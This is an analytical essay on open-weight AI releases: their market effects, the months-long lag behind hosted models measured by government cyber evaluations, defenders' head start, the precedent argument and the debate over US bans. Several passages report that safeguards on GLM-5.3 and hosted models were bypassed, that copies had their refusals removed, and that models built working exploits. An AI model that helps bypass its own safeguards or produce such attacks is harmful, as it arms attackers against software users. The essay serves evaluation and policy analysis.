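The model offers a plausible reason for weaker developers to be more open, since they are less likely to keep customers anyway. But Xu and colleagues didn't test it on market data, and it fits the most permissive releases badly. The developer in the model still collects a fee for each use, but one that publishes under the MIT licence, as DeepSeek did with R1, can't charge people who run the weights themselves.

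### Who gained?

The releases don't seem to have badly weakened the leading American companies so far. Use of their models grew enormously after R1, and closed models kept their high prices. Some customers did leave, and Taboga mentions Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. The fall to 23% of tokens would be much worse for the leading companies if it came from customers like Lindy than if it came from new work that nobody would have done at closed-model prices.

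*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, suggests that much of the work done with open models could be new. People there mostly use open models for large volumes of less valuable tasks and pay for closed models when more is at stake. This pattern fits a growing market better than a mass move away from closed models, but it is a snapshot of which models people use for which tasks. To learn whether customers switched, researchers would need to follow them individually and see whether their spending on closed models fell when they began using open ones.

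Chip and cloud companies may have gained from the extra use. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same months of 2026. Taboga sees this as an example of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases demand so much that total consumption of the resource rises.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10% price cut raises use by only slightly more than 10% in the short run, which would leave total spending about where it was. People may respond more strongly over several years as they find new uses for cheap models. Nvidia's customers also buy its chips to train and run closed models, so its revenue would probably have grown a great deal even without R1. Its sales show that investors were wrong to fear a collapse in demand in January 2025, but not how much of the growth came from open models. Figures on how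 much computing power companies use to run open models, and how much they profit from it, would help, but none of these studies has them.

Almost all of this evidence comes from 2025 and 2026, when the best open models were close to the frontier. OpenRouter launched in 2023, so there are no comparable sales figures for GPT-J's first two years. GPT-J probably had little effect on prices, because it was much weaker than the models OpenAI was selling and few businesses had yet built anything on a language model.

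## How long hosted models stay ahead, and what the delay is worth

In 2021, GPT-J was too far behind OpenAI's models to push down their prices, but by 2026 the best open models trailed the best hosted ones by only a few months. The delay also matters for safety because, until an open model catches up, people can use a new capability only through a developer that can monitor their use and close their accounts. Some people argue that defenders can use those months to protect whatever the capability threatens.

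### Counting the months

To measure a lag, a researcher gives an open-weight model a test, looks for the earliest hosted model that did as well, and counts the months between the two releases:

*lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the earliest hosted model with the same score*

For example, OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached the same threshold in January 2025. *How far behind are open models?* puts that gap at 4.3 months.

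This method tends to overstate the lag. The first hosted model to pass a given score may have been lucky, and people usually test more hosted models than open ones, which gives hosted models more chances to get a lucky score. The lag also grows every day until someone publishes a better open model. If a company publishes one every three months, and each is four months behind when it comes out, the lag reaches almost seven months just before the next release.

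A bigger problem is that the lag can be measured only after an open model has caught up. In January 2025 anyone could see that R1 had caught up with o1-preview, which was then four months old. But a defender in September 2024 would have wanted to know how long o1-preview's abilities would be available only on OpenAI's servers, and nobody could measure that yet. Using past lags as a forecast assumes that the lag will stay the same, and it hasn't always done so.

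Others took six months to match GPT-2. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and outsiders could not get the weights of a model that size until Meta released OPT two years later. Even then, Meta gave the largest version only to researchers who applied. BLOOM, which anyone could download, came out in July 2022, 26 months after GPT-3. EleutherAI began writing training code for a copy of GPT-3 in December 2020, but the model it finished in February 2022 had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

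A large company could have released the weights of a model as large as GPT-3 much sooner. Meta's log of its work on OPT covers only about 11 weeks, and AI21 was already selling access to a model of that size in 2021 but did not release the weights. As with GPT-2, the delay depended mostly on when a group with enough computing power wanted to publish. By 2026 several Chinese companies were competing to do so, which is probably a large part of why the delay has become so much shorter.

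### Two governments test GLM-5.2

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute compares the hacking skills of two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with those of earlier hosted models.

The institute first used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as breaking a cipher or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 suit someone with one to three years' experience, 19 suit someone with three to ten years' experience, and eight require an expert. Each model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5,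 which was five months older.

The second kind of test simulated an attack on a whole network. In one called "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps in sequence to break into a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best hosted model of its time.

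AISI estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025. It treats the result from simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It's also unclear whether a model that stalls lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. Nobody defends these networks, so finishing one doesn't show that a model could break into a well-run company. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag is probably a little shorter.

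The open models were much cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro only $0.28. AISI gave every model the same number of attempts, but an attacker is more likely to have a fixed budget. At those prices, one attempt with Opus 4.5 costs as much as about 45 with V4-Pro. If each of the 45 had a 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 90% of the time:

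*1 − 0.95^45 ≈ 0.90*

That assumes the attempts are independent, and a model that lacks the knowledge a task requires will often fail the same way every time. Still, the effective lag for an attacker with little money is shorter than AISI measured.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 in the same month. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also matches the model's hacking skills to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, but matches its general ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. CAISI combined its tests using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which tasks each model solves. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%.

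The separate scores show how much the result depends on the choice of test. Mythos Preview, in the last column, is an Anthropic model that only selected organisations could use.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on part of Chrome) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
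| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (high school maths problems) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100.0% | 99.5% |

The maths and science tests alone would suggest almost no lag, because all four models answer nearly every question correctly, which leaves little room for a stronger model to score higher. PortBench is harder, and CAISI keeps it private, so developers are unlikely to have trained on its questions. GLM-5.2 scored well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, although Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

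By contrast, the tests by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep put GLM-5.2 level with leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Researchers at Graphistry also suggested that Z.ai might have trained the model on answers from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If the researchers are right, selling access to a strong model helps others catch up with it, even when the weights stay secret.

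CAISI measured the American models' abilities with their outer safeguards switched off. That is the right way to compare ability, but the public can use those models only with the safeguards on. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten attack-building tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards. If the hosted services keep blocking a criminal, an open model four months behind could therefore be a real improvement on anything he could use before.

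### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the wider indexes

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it at 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. (CAISI's report two weeks earlier scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark, so a difference of two or three points means little.) In "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable hosted models completed it in six and seven.

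A lag measured in months would not show the most important difference between K3 and the best hosted models. The worst thing an attacker can do with a software flaw is run code of their choice on the target. The best hosted models did this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, and K3 did it for none.

GLM-5.3 came out four weeks after K3's weights and seems to have closed much of that gap. Z.ai reports that it scored 54.4% on a test that Axios identifies as ExploitBench. That is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, though Z.ai may have run the test differently. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report from Anthropic, concludes that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could when Anthropic announced it on 7 April. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August,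 so by this standard the lag was about four and a half months.

Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic sells hosted models and benefits if people think open ones are dangerous. But Z.ai's own scores support the same conclusion, and CAISI's September assessment, which Fasano and colleagues quote, also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

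Epoch AI estimates a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index that combines many hacking benchmarks, and puts GLM-5.3 level with the best hosted models of about January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI had found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on a similar index.

These results can both be right. GLM-5.3 may have learned to build complete attacks, which is the threshold Anthropic cares about, without being as good as Mythos Preview overall. The shorter figure is the relevant one for a defender preparing for the first dangerous open model. Open models may take much longer to match everything Mythos Preview can do. If they stayed six months behind the hosted trend, they would need about 13 months to match a model that was seven months ahead of that trend.

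Lyptus Research measured hacking ability by how long a task would take a human expert. According to The Decoder, the length of task that the leading models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trail by about 5.7 months. Open models can therefore handle tasks about half as long. The same study shows how sensitive such results are to the test's budget. With ten million tokens instead of two million, GPT-5.3 Codex went from tasks of 3.1 hours to tasks of 10.5 hours. At the current rate of doubling, that equals about ten months of progress, more than the whole lag:

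*log₂(10.5 ÷ 3.1) × 5.7 months ≈ 10 months*

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged state-of-the-art closed models in general ability by an average of three months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) updated this to four months for the period since January 2026.

| Measured by | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag, months |
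|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | the best available | general | 3 |
| Edwards and Emberson | the best since January 2026 | general | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | general | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | hacking | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | narrow hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | V4-Pro | narrow hacking tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | attacks on simulated networks | nearly 7 |
| Lyptus Research | open models as a group | length of hacking tasks | 5.7 |
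| Barry | GLM-5.3 | hacking | 6–7 |

CAISI found that open models lag further behind in general ability than in hacking, while Epoch AI found the opposite. The two tested different sets of models, but the contradiction suggests that the choice of benchmarks affects the measured lag at least as much as the field does. "Three to seven months" is a fair summary, and I would not trust a more exact estimate.

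### What defenders did with the head start

The delay matters because few other safeguards work once the weights are public. Researchers are trying to build open models that resist tampering, but none yet withstands every attack, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

Anthropic built Project Glasswing on the idea that a delay gives defenders time. It gave Mythos Preview to chosen defenders in April, 20 weeks before anyone could download GLM-5.3. That head start protects a system only if someone finds the flaw, the software's maintainers write and release a fix, and the system's owner installs it before attackers get a similar model. Some attacks still happen during the head start, because some hackers use prompts to get past the safeguards on hosted models.

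Defenders clearly found flaws, but there is less evidence that the flaws were fixed. Fasano and colleagues say the project's partners found more than 10,000 in critical software. In the project's scan of open-source software, maintainers had fixed only about 14% of the reported flaws by late May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did far better and fixed 271 flaws with early access to the model, according to Foxxelabs' *Mozilla's 271-Vulnerability Fix*. Firefox updates itself, so those fixes would have reached most users.

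Fixing most of the flaws in a program still leaves a good deal of risk, because an attacker may need only one or two. Suppose defenders have fixed 90% of the flaws that a model could find, and an attacker's model finds five at random. The chance that at least one is still unfixed is 41% (1 − 0.9^5). If defenders have fixed only 14%, the chance is nearly 100%. Defenders would have better odds if different models tended to find the same flaws first, which seems plausible.

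The Epoch AI experiment described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) provides a test of this in Firefox. GLM-5.3 built a website that could steal visitors' files, and it succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, months after Mozilla had begun using the stronger model.

GLM-5.3 did this by reading Mozilla's fixes. Firefox's code is public, so an attacker can read a fix and locate the flaw before users receive the update. The model had up to 48 hours for each attack, and the fastest took 12. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and earlier experiments. The fixes studied in Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* were public for a median of 19 days before release.

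The attacks on the most recent versions needed a separate, unpublished flaw as well as the published fixes. Mozilla repaired that flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it. So months of work with a stronger model had left at least one serious flaw that a weaker model could find. But GLM-5.3 failed to break into Chrome, although the researchers spent about as much on that attempt. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a newer open model might succeed.

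Lambert doubts that the head start achieved much. In the autumn, after a quiet first month with GLM-5.3, he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He thought there would have been more security incidents but no sudden jump in risk. He added that attackers who have found a flaw in Firefox still have to get people to visit their website.

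GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had been using Mythos Preview for 20 weeks. The quiet September could mean that the ability was never very dangerous, or that defenders had used the time well. Nobody can observe what attackers would have done with the same ability in April, when the flaws that Mozilla and others later fixed were still open. The rush of disclosures in October doesn't settle the question either, because its causes are unclear.

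### Is the window closing?

AISI's figures suggest that the time available to prepare is getting shorter, at least for hacking. On Epoch AI's general index, the lag grew slightly over a similar period, from three months to four, and Epoch AI's hacking figure for GLM-5.3 is at the upper end of AISI's range for GLM-5.2. The lag has clearly shrunk since GPT-3, but the evidence on whether it is still shrinking is mixed.

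The amount of hardware needed to run open models may be falling faster than their lag behind hosted ones. In *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, jyn (2026) estimates that GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of GLM-5.3, can run on equipment costing $5,000 to $15,000. Others had already published a copy with its refusals removed. Defenders therefore face two deadlines: the release of a large open model that anyone who can rent a cluster of processors can use, and the later release of a small one that people can run at home without leaving a record with a hosting company. jyn thinks defenders still have time to find and fix flaws using the strongest models.

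Defenders could also make better use of a short window. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to release them, and avoid publishing fixes at the same time for flaws that an attacker could combine. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but that still leaves time for a 12-hour attack. Keeping source code secret helps only partly, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out what a Windows update fixed by examining the compiled program.

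### Systems nobody patches and harms with no patch

Firefox is close to the best case for defenders. Anthropic notes that fixes for business software typically take many weeks or months, and some systems never get them. The hacker in Zhuhai relied on attack code that was already public, which works only on machines whose owners haven't installed a fix.

A delay still has some value for these systems, because attacks that start later do less damage in total. Suppose a new ability would lead to 100 break-ins a month at organisations that never patch anything. A six-month delay prevents 600 break-ins, even though the organisations are no safer when it ends. If another group starts with the same risk but steadily cuts it to half over those six months by patching, the delay prevents the 450 break-ins that group would have suffered in that time.

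In both cases, the benefit of the delay is avoiding the harm the ability would have done in that time. This assumes that organisations patch at the same speed whether or not attackers have the model. If they patch only once they feel threatened, a six-month delay may just postpone the patching. The calculation also leaves out defenders who have no early access, such as Hugging Face, which needed an open model to investigate a break-in in July. A longer delay would leave them without good tools for longer.

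Software updates can't protect people from some harms. They can't make readers better at spotting propaganda, for example, and the detector OpenAI built during GPT-2's staged release was too inaccurate to use alone. Biological weapons are a more serious example. Preparing for a new pathogen means developing vaccines, stockpiling equipment and checking who orders dangerous DNA, and much of that takes years.

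CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so this shows weaker safeguards and not necessarily a greater ability to cause harm. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities, so the lag in biology could be shorter or longer than four to seven months.

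## Whether past releases are a guide to stronger models

Nobody has traced a catastrophe to the release of a language model's weights. Some people conclude that warnings about the next model deserve less attention than warnings about GPT-2 got in 2019. Others reply that the early models were too weak to do much damage, so the lack of catastrophes from them is poor evidence about stronger ones.

The phrase "below the frontier" adds to the confusion because it only compares a model with its rivals and doesn't limit what the model can do. GPT-J in 2021 and GLM-5.3 in August 2026 were both below the frontier, but GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software without human help. Anyone who cites GPT-J as a precedent for GLM-5.3 has to explain why that difference doesn't matter.

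### The argument from precedent

The argument has three premises that people state and a fourth that they usually leave out:

1. Before earlier releases, well-informed people warned of serious harm.
2. Developers published the weights anyway, or somebody leaked them.
3. No disaster followed.
4. The next models are like the earlier ones in whatever determines how much harm they do.

If all four are true, new warnings deserve less weight.

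People who rely on the first and third premises often confuse lesser harms with disasters. In 2019, OpenAI warned that GPT-2 could be used for fake news, impersonation and spam, which are bad but well short of a disaster. Harms of roughly that kind followed later releases, as with Dougan's propaganda sites, though they were smaller than many people had feared. The absence of a disaster counts against people who predicted one, but OpenAI's warnings did not.

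The argument is much stronger when its proponents can explain why past releases have caused little visible harm. Narayanan and Kapoor offered an explanation after the LLaMA leak, arguing that writing was never the main expense of an influence campaign, so cheaper writing wouldn't change much. If they are right, the fourth premise holds for propaganda even as models improve, because the propagandist still has to find an audience. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* applies the same reasoning to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, where the hard constraints include practical expertise, materials, equipment and access to a laboratory. Lambert similarly noted that a hacker with a working attack on Firefox still has to get people to visit a website.

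These explanations also suggest when past releases would stop being a guide to stronger models. An explanation based on a bottleneck holds only until a model can do the slow part of the work. In phishing, the slow part was researching each victim, and models can already do that.

Some people argue that forecasters who were wrong about GPT-2 will probably be wrong again about stronger models. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the forecasters said a disaster was. If someone gives each of five releases an independent 10% chance of disaster, there is a 59% chance that none of the five leads to one (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). Five releases without a disaster are therefore little reason to dismiss that person's next warning, though they would be a good reason if the person had said 90%. Few of the early warnings included a probability, so it is hard to judge how accurate they were.

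### Harm that begins above a threshold

The standard reply is to deny the fourth premise. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that openness had so far brought substantial net benefits in most software and AI development, but argued that some models of the near future might be dangerous enough to outweigh those benefits. They were concerned with extreme risks, meaning significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society, and judged that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable enough to pose them.

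On this view, one should expect a long series of harmless releases before the first harmful one. Seger and colleagues recommend that developers assess each highly capable model before publishing it, including what others could turn it into by fine-tuning, and hold some back "at least initially". They allow that a model might become safe to release later, once society is better prepared. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, make the same point about a later generation of models. They also worry that if nobody tests for dangerous abilities in advance, people may discover them only after someone has misused the model, when nobody can recall the weights.

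The problem with this reply is that its defenders can keep moving the threshold, saying after each harmless release that the next model is the dangerous one. Seger and colleagues wrote in 2023 about models "likely to be developed in the near future" that would match or beat people across a broad range of mental tasks. Three years later, open models do so on many tests, and no extreme harm has followed. This counts only slightly against the paper, because it said that releasing *some* such models *may* be too risky.

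The threshold view can be tested if someone names the ability in advance. Anthropic did this for hacking in April 2026, when it withheld Mythos Preview because the model could build complete attacks without help. GLM-5.3 made that ability publicly available in August, but the result is still unclear because nobody knows what caused the surge in disclosed security flaws in October.

An attacker may also have done serious damage with an open-weight model. According to public accounts cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. That would be worse than any earlier case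 involving an open-weight model. But DeepSeek also sells access to its models, so the attacker may not have needed the weights.

The case also fits badly with a sharp threshold. In the British tests in July, DeepSeek's V4-Pro was weaker at hacking than even GLM-5.2. If a model of about that strength, with good tools, was enough in this case, then the danger from hacking probably rises gradually with capability, and people can do a lot of harm with models below the line that Anthropic drew.

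### What thirty quiet releases can show

Suppose 30 comparable releases have passed without a catastrophe. If each had the same chance *p* of causing one, independently of the others, the chance of 30 quiet releases would be (1 − *p*)^30. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%:

*(1 − 0.095)^30 ≈ 0.05*

After 30 releases without a catastrophe, we can be 95% confident that the chance of catastrophe per release is no more than about 10%. (Dividing three by the number of releases gives nearly the same answer.) The true chance could be far lower, or even zero. But it could also be 5%, since at that rate 30 releases in a row would pass without a catastrophe about one time in five.

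An upper limit of 10% on the risk per release might be tolerable for a bad month of spam, but it is too high to be useful for a pandemic. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 releases without a catastrophe, and even at a 1% risk per release, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 30 releases would be 26%.

The answer also depends heavily on which releases count as comparable:

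| Releases counted as comparable | Number | Highest chance per release that the record allows |
|---|---|---|
| every open-weight model that Lambert and Brand track | about 1,500 | 0.2% |
| an illustrative set of prominent releases | 30 | 9.5% |
| GLM-5.3, as the first that could build complete attacks unaided | 1 | 95% |

The first row is less reassuring than it looks, because most of those 1,500 models are small or are variants of each other, and nobody feared them. Counting them as trials assumes that each was as likely to cause a catastrophe as the next strong model is. Using the last row assumes that nothing before GLM-5.3 is informative, which seems too strict, since earlier models were also of some use to hackers. The calculation can't help with choosing a row, because that choice amounts to deciding whether the fourth premise is true.

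The record of harm from past releases is incomplete, because people can misuse weights for as long as copies exist. By early December 2026, GLM-5.3 had been public for little more than three months, compared with seven years for GPT-2. Hidden cases are less of a problem in counts of catastrophes than in counts of fraud or propaganda, because a catastrophe would be hard to miss, though investigators might not learn which model the attacker had used.

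The limit doesn't hold at all if the risk has a threshold. Suppose releases are harmless below some level of ability and have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe above it. If all 30 models were below that level, none of them could have caused a catastrophe. The same is true if open models can never cause one. The absence of catastrophes so far is therefore not evidence for either theory over the other, though it is strong evidence against a third theory, that every release so far carried a 10% risk.

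Most people are unsure whether there is a threshold and where it would be, and for them the quiet record has a slightly odd implication. Say they start with a 50% chance that none of the next ten steps in capability is dangerous, and spread the other 50% evenly, so that each step has a 5% chance of being the first dangerous one. Six steps then pass without a disaster. The chance that a dangerous step lies among the remaining four is now 29%, down from 50% for the original ten. But the chance that the very next step is the dangerous one has gone up from 5% to 7%:

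*0.05 ÷ (0.50 + 4 × 0.05) ≈ 0.07*

So the record of past releases can be a good reason to worry less about open models in general without being a reason to worry less about the next release. The example assumes that a dangerous model would cause a visible disaster immediately. If the disaster might take years, the steps that have passed without one count for less in both calculations.

### Biological weapons as a test

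Biological weapons are the usual example of harm that might begin only above a threshold. If the bottleneck argument is right, better text won't help an amateur who lacks laboratory skills. Three research groups have tested how much language models help, each at a different stage from idea to laboratory work.

| Study | Models tested | Participants' task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
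| Gopal and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2 with its safeguards removed | find out how to obtain a pandemic virus | ordinary Llama 2 | some got nearly all the key information |
| RAND, 2024 | two unnamed models from 2023 | plan an attack on paper | internet only | no significant difference |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | models of mid-2025 | carry out laboratory tasks | internet only | no significant difference |

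Gopal and colleagues at MIT held a hackathon in which participants posed as attackers and put the same openly malicious requests to two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Meta's version usually refused, but a version that others had altered to remove its refusals gave some participants nearly all the important information they asked for. The researchers concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models, however well the developer protected them, would give more people the ability to acquire pandemic agents.

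The experiment shows that removing Llama 2's refusals was enough to extract the information, but not that Llama 2 made anyone more dangerous. The experiment had no comparison group with only the internet, and the model had learned what it knew largely from public text. Participants also gathered information without having to act on it. The conclusion about future models repeats the threshold argument and goes well beyond what the experiment tested.

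*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), by Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, an American research organisation, describes an exercise in which twelve main teams of three people planned a biological attack. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task over seven weeks. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model. Experts then judged how workable the plans were, without anyone carrying them out. Plans made with a model did not score better by a statistically significant margin.

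Only four of the twelve teams worked without a model, so RAND's exercise could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It is still reasonable evidence that the models of 2023 didn't turn amateurs into competent planners. RAND said the result applied to the models it had tested and might not hold for later ones.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) comes closest to testing the bottleneck directly. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The participants then attempted real laboratory tasks that stood in for part of the work an attacker would need to do. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

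More than nine in ten people failed in each group, which supports the view that hands-on skill is a real barrier. The result is striking because Götting and colleagues had reported earlier in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 outscored most expert virologists on a written test about troubleshooting laboratory work. A model's ability to answer written questions was evidently not enough to get a novice through the practical work.

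The trial found no significant difference, but it can't rule out a sizeable effect. Because so few people finished, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points fewer completions with models to six points more, which would nearly double the success rate. The group with models also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

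None of the three studies covers the open models that people argued about in 2026. If open models trail the best hosted ones by three to seven months, they reached the general level of mid-2025 at around the turn of the year. The trial is therefore decent evidence about open models released up to then, and much weaker evidence about Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. The obvious missing experiment is the same trial with a 2026 open model whose refusals someone has removed. (OpenAI's own tests of a modified gpt-oss come up in the next section.)

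The precedent has held up at each stage that anyone has compared properly, and the predictions of the threshold argument's supporters have a weaker record. But each study came out months after the models it tested, so if a threshold exists, a trial like Hong's would probably find it only after someone had published the weights.

### Kimi K3 and the proposed bans

In the summer of 2026, this became a public dispute about whether the United States should restrict Chinese open models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several plans that officials had already considered in 2025. The Commerce Department considered adding some Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations with which Americans need a licence to do certain business. It also drafted supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. The White House considered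 letting American companies host such models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation stopped all of these plans.

Moonshot's launch of K3 in July revived them, because the model came close to the best American ones and cost much less. That weekend, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", as quoted by Krywko (2026) in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Ball also guessed that the administration would eventually create enough regulatory risk around Chinese models to deter most American companies from using them. According to IT之家's *OpenAI高管批Kimi K3开源，硅谷多方驳斥其观点* (2026), he later explained that this was a prediction and not a recommendation, and that he supports open models until AI becomes too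 dangerous.

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. One of Axios' anonymous sources said that these laboratories or their allies had brought the administration an idea for a ban every three to five months. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman denied taking part in any such conversation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company had never advocated a ban. The accounts of the anonymous source, Brockman and Amodei could all be true if the approaches came from allies or other staff, but the claim of regular lobbying comes from one unnamed person.

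On 24 July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and 22 other organisations published an open letter asking the US government not to restrict open weights. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that had not signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Moonshot published K3's weights on the Monday after that weekend.

### The letter's precedent is software

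Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) uses open-source software as its precedent and doesn't mention any earlier language model, despite the uneventful record of releases since GPT-2. It says that pioneers in the 1980s challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept control of their code, and that software from that movement now supports most of the internet. The signatories expect open models to be safer for the same reason that open code can be, which is that more people can find and fix faults.

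Seger and colleagues had challenged this comparison with open-source software three years earlier. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, its maintainers can usually fix it, and most users want the fixed version. Flaws in a model take longer to study and are harder to fix. The developer also can't make anyone adopt a safer version, and people who want to misuse the model have good reason to keep the old one. The history of open-source software is therefore good evidence that openness spreads technology and lowers costs, but weak evidence that it will make models harder to misuse.

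The signatories have a stronger argument when they say that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Hugging Face's investigation of its break-in that same month, for example, needed GLM-5.2. Z.ai made the same argument for GLM-5.3 in August. The company wrote, in a post quoted by Axios, that an open world "must also have an open shield," and it claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them high-severity or critical. It also offered to have a model scan open-source projects for their maintainers. These claims are about what defenders can do with current models, and people can check them without relying on history. The letter offers no evidence on whether attackers gain more than defenders.

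Smaller companies argued mainly from what they stood to lose. Harry Godfrey runs the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies. In *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), he calls a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies". This forecast has no real precedent, since the United States has never banned a widely used family of models. Nagle and Yue's low estimate of what open models save their users suggests that the average buyer would have coped with a ban, but that may not be true of a startup that has built its product on a fine-tuned Qwen.

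### Anthropic's case for testing

In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (27 July), Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He opposes a ban, partly because forbidding law-abiding American businesses to use K3 would do nothing to stop terrorists or hostile governments. This seems right. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that Alibaba's and Huawei's computing systems could already run K3, so people outside the United States would not have needed American hosts.

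Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. He points out that such a government could do this with a secret model, so he puts more weight on keeping advanced chips out of China and on stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. To guard against misuse by criminals and terrorists, he wants mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

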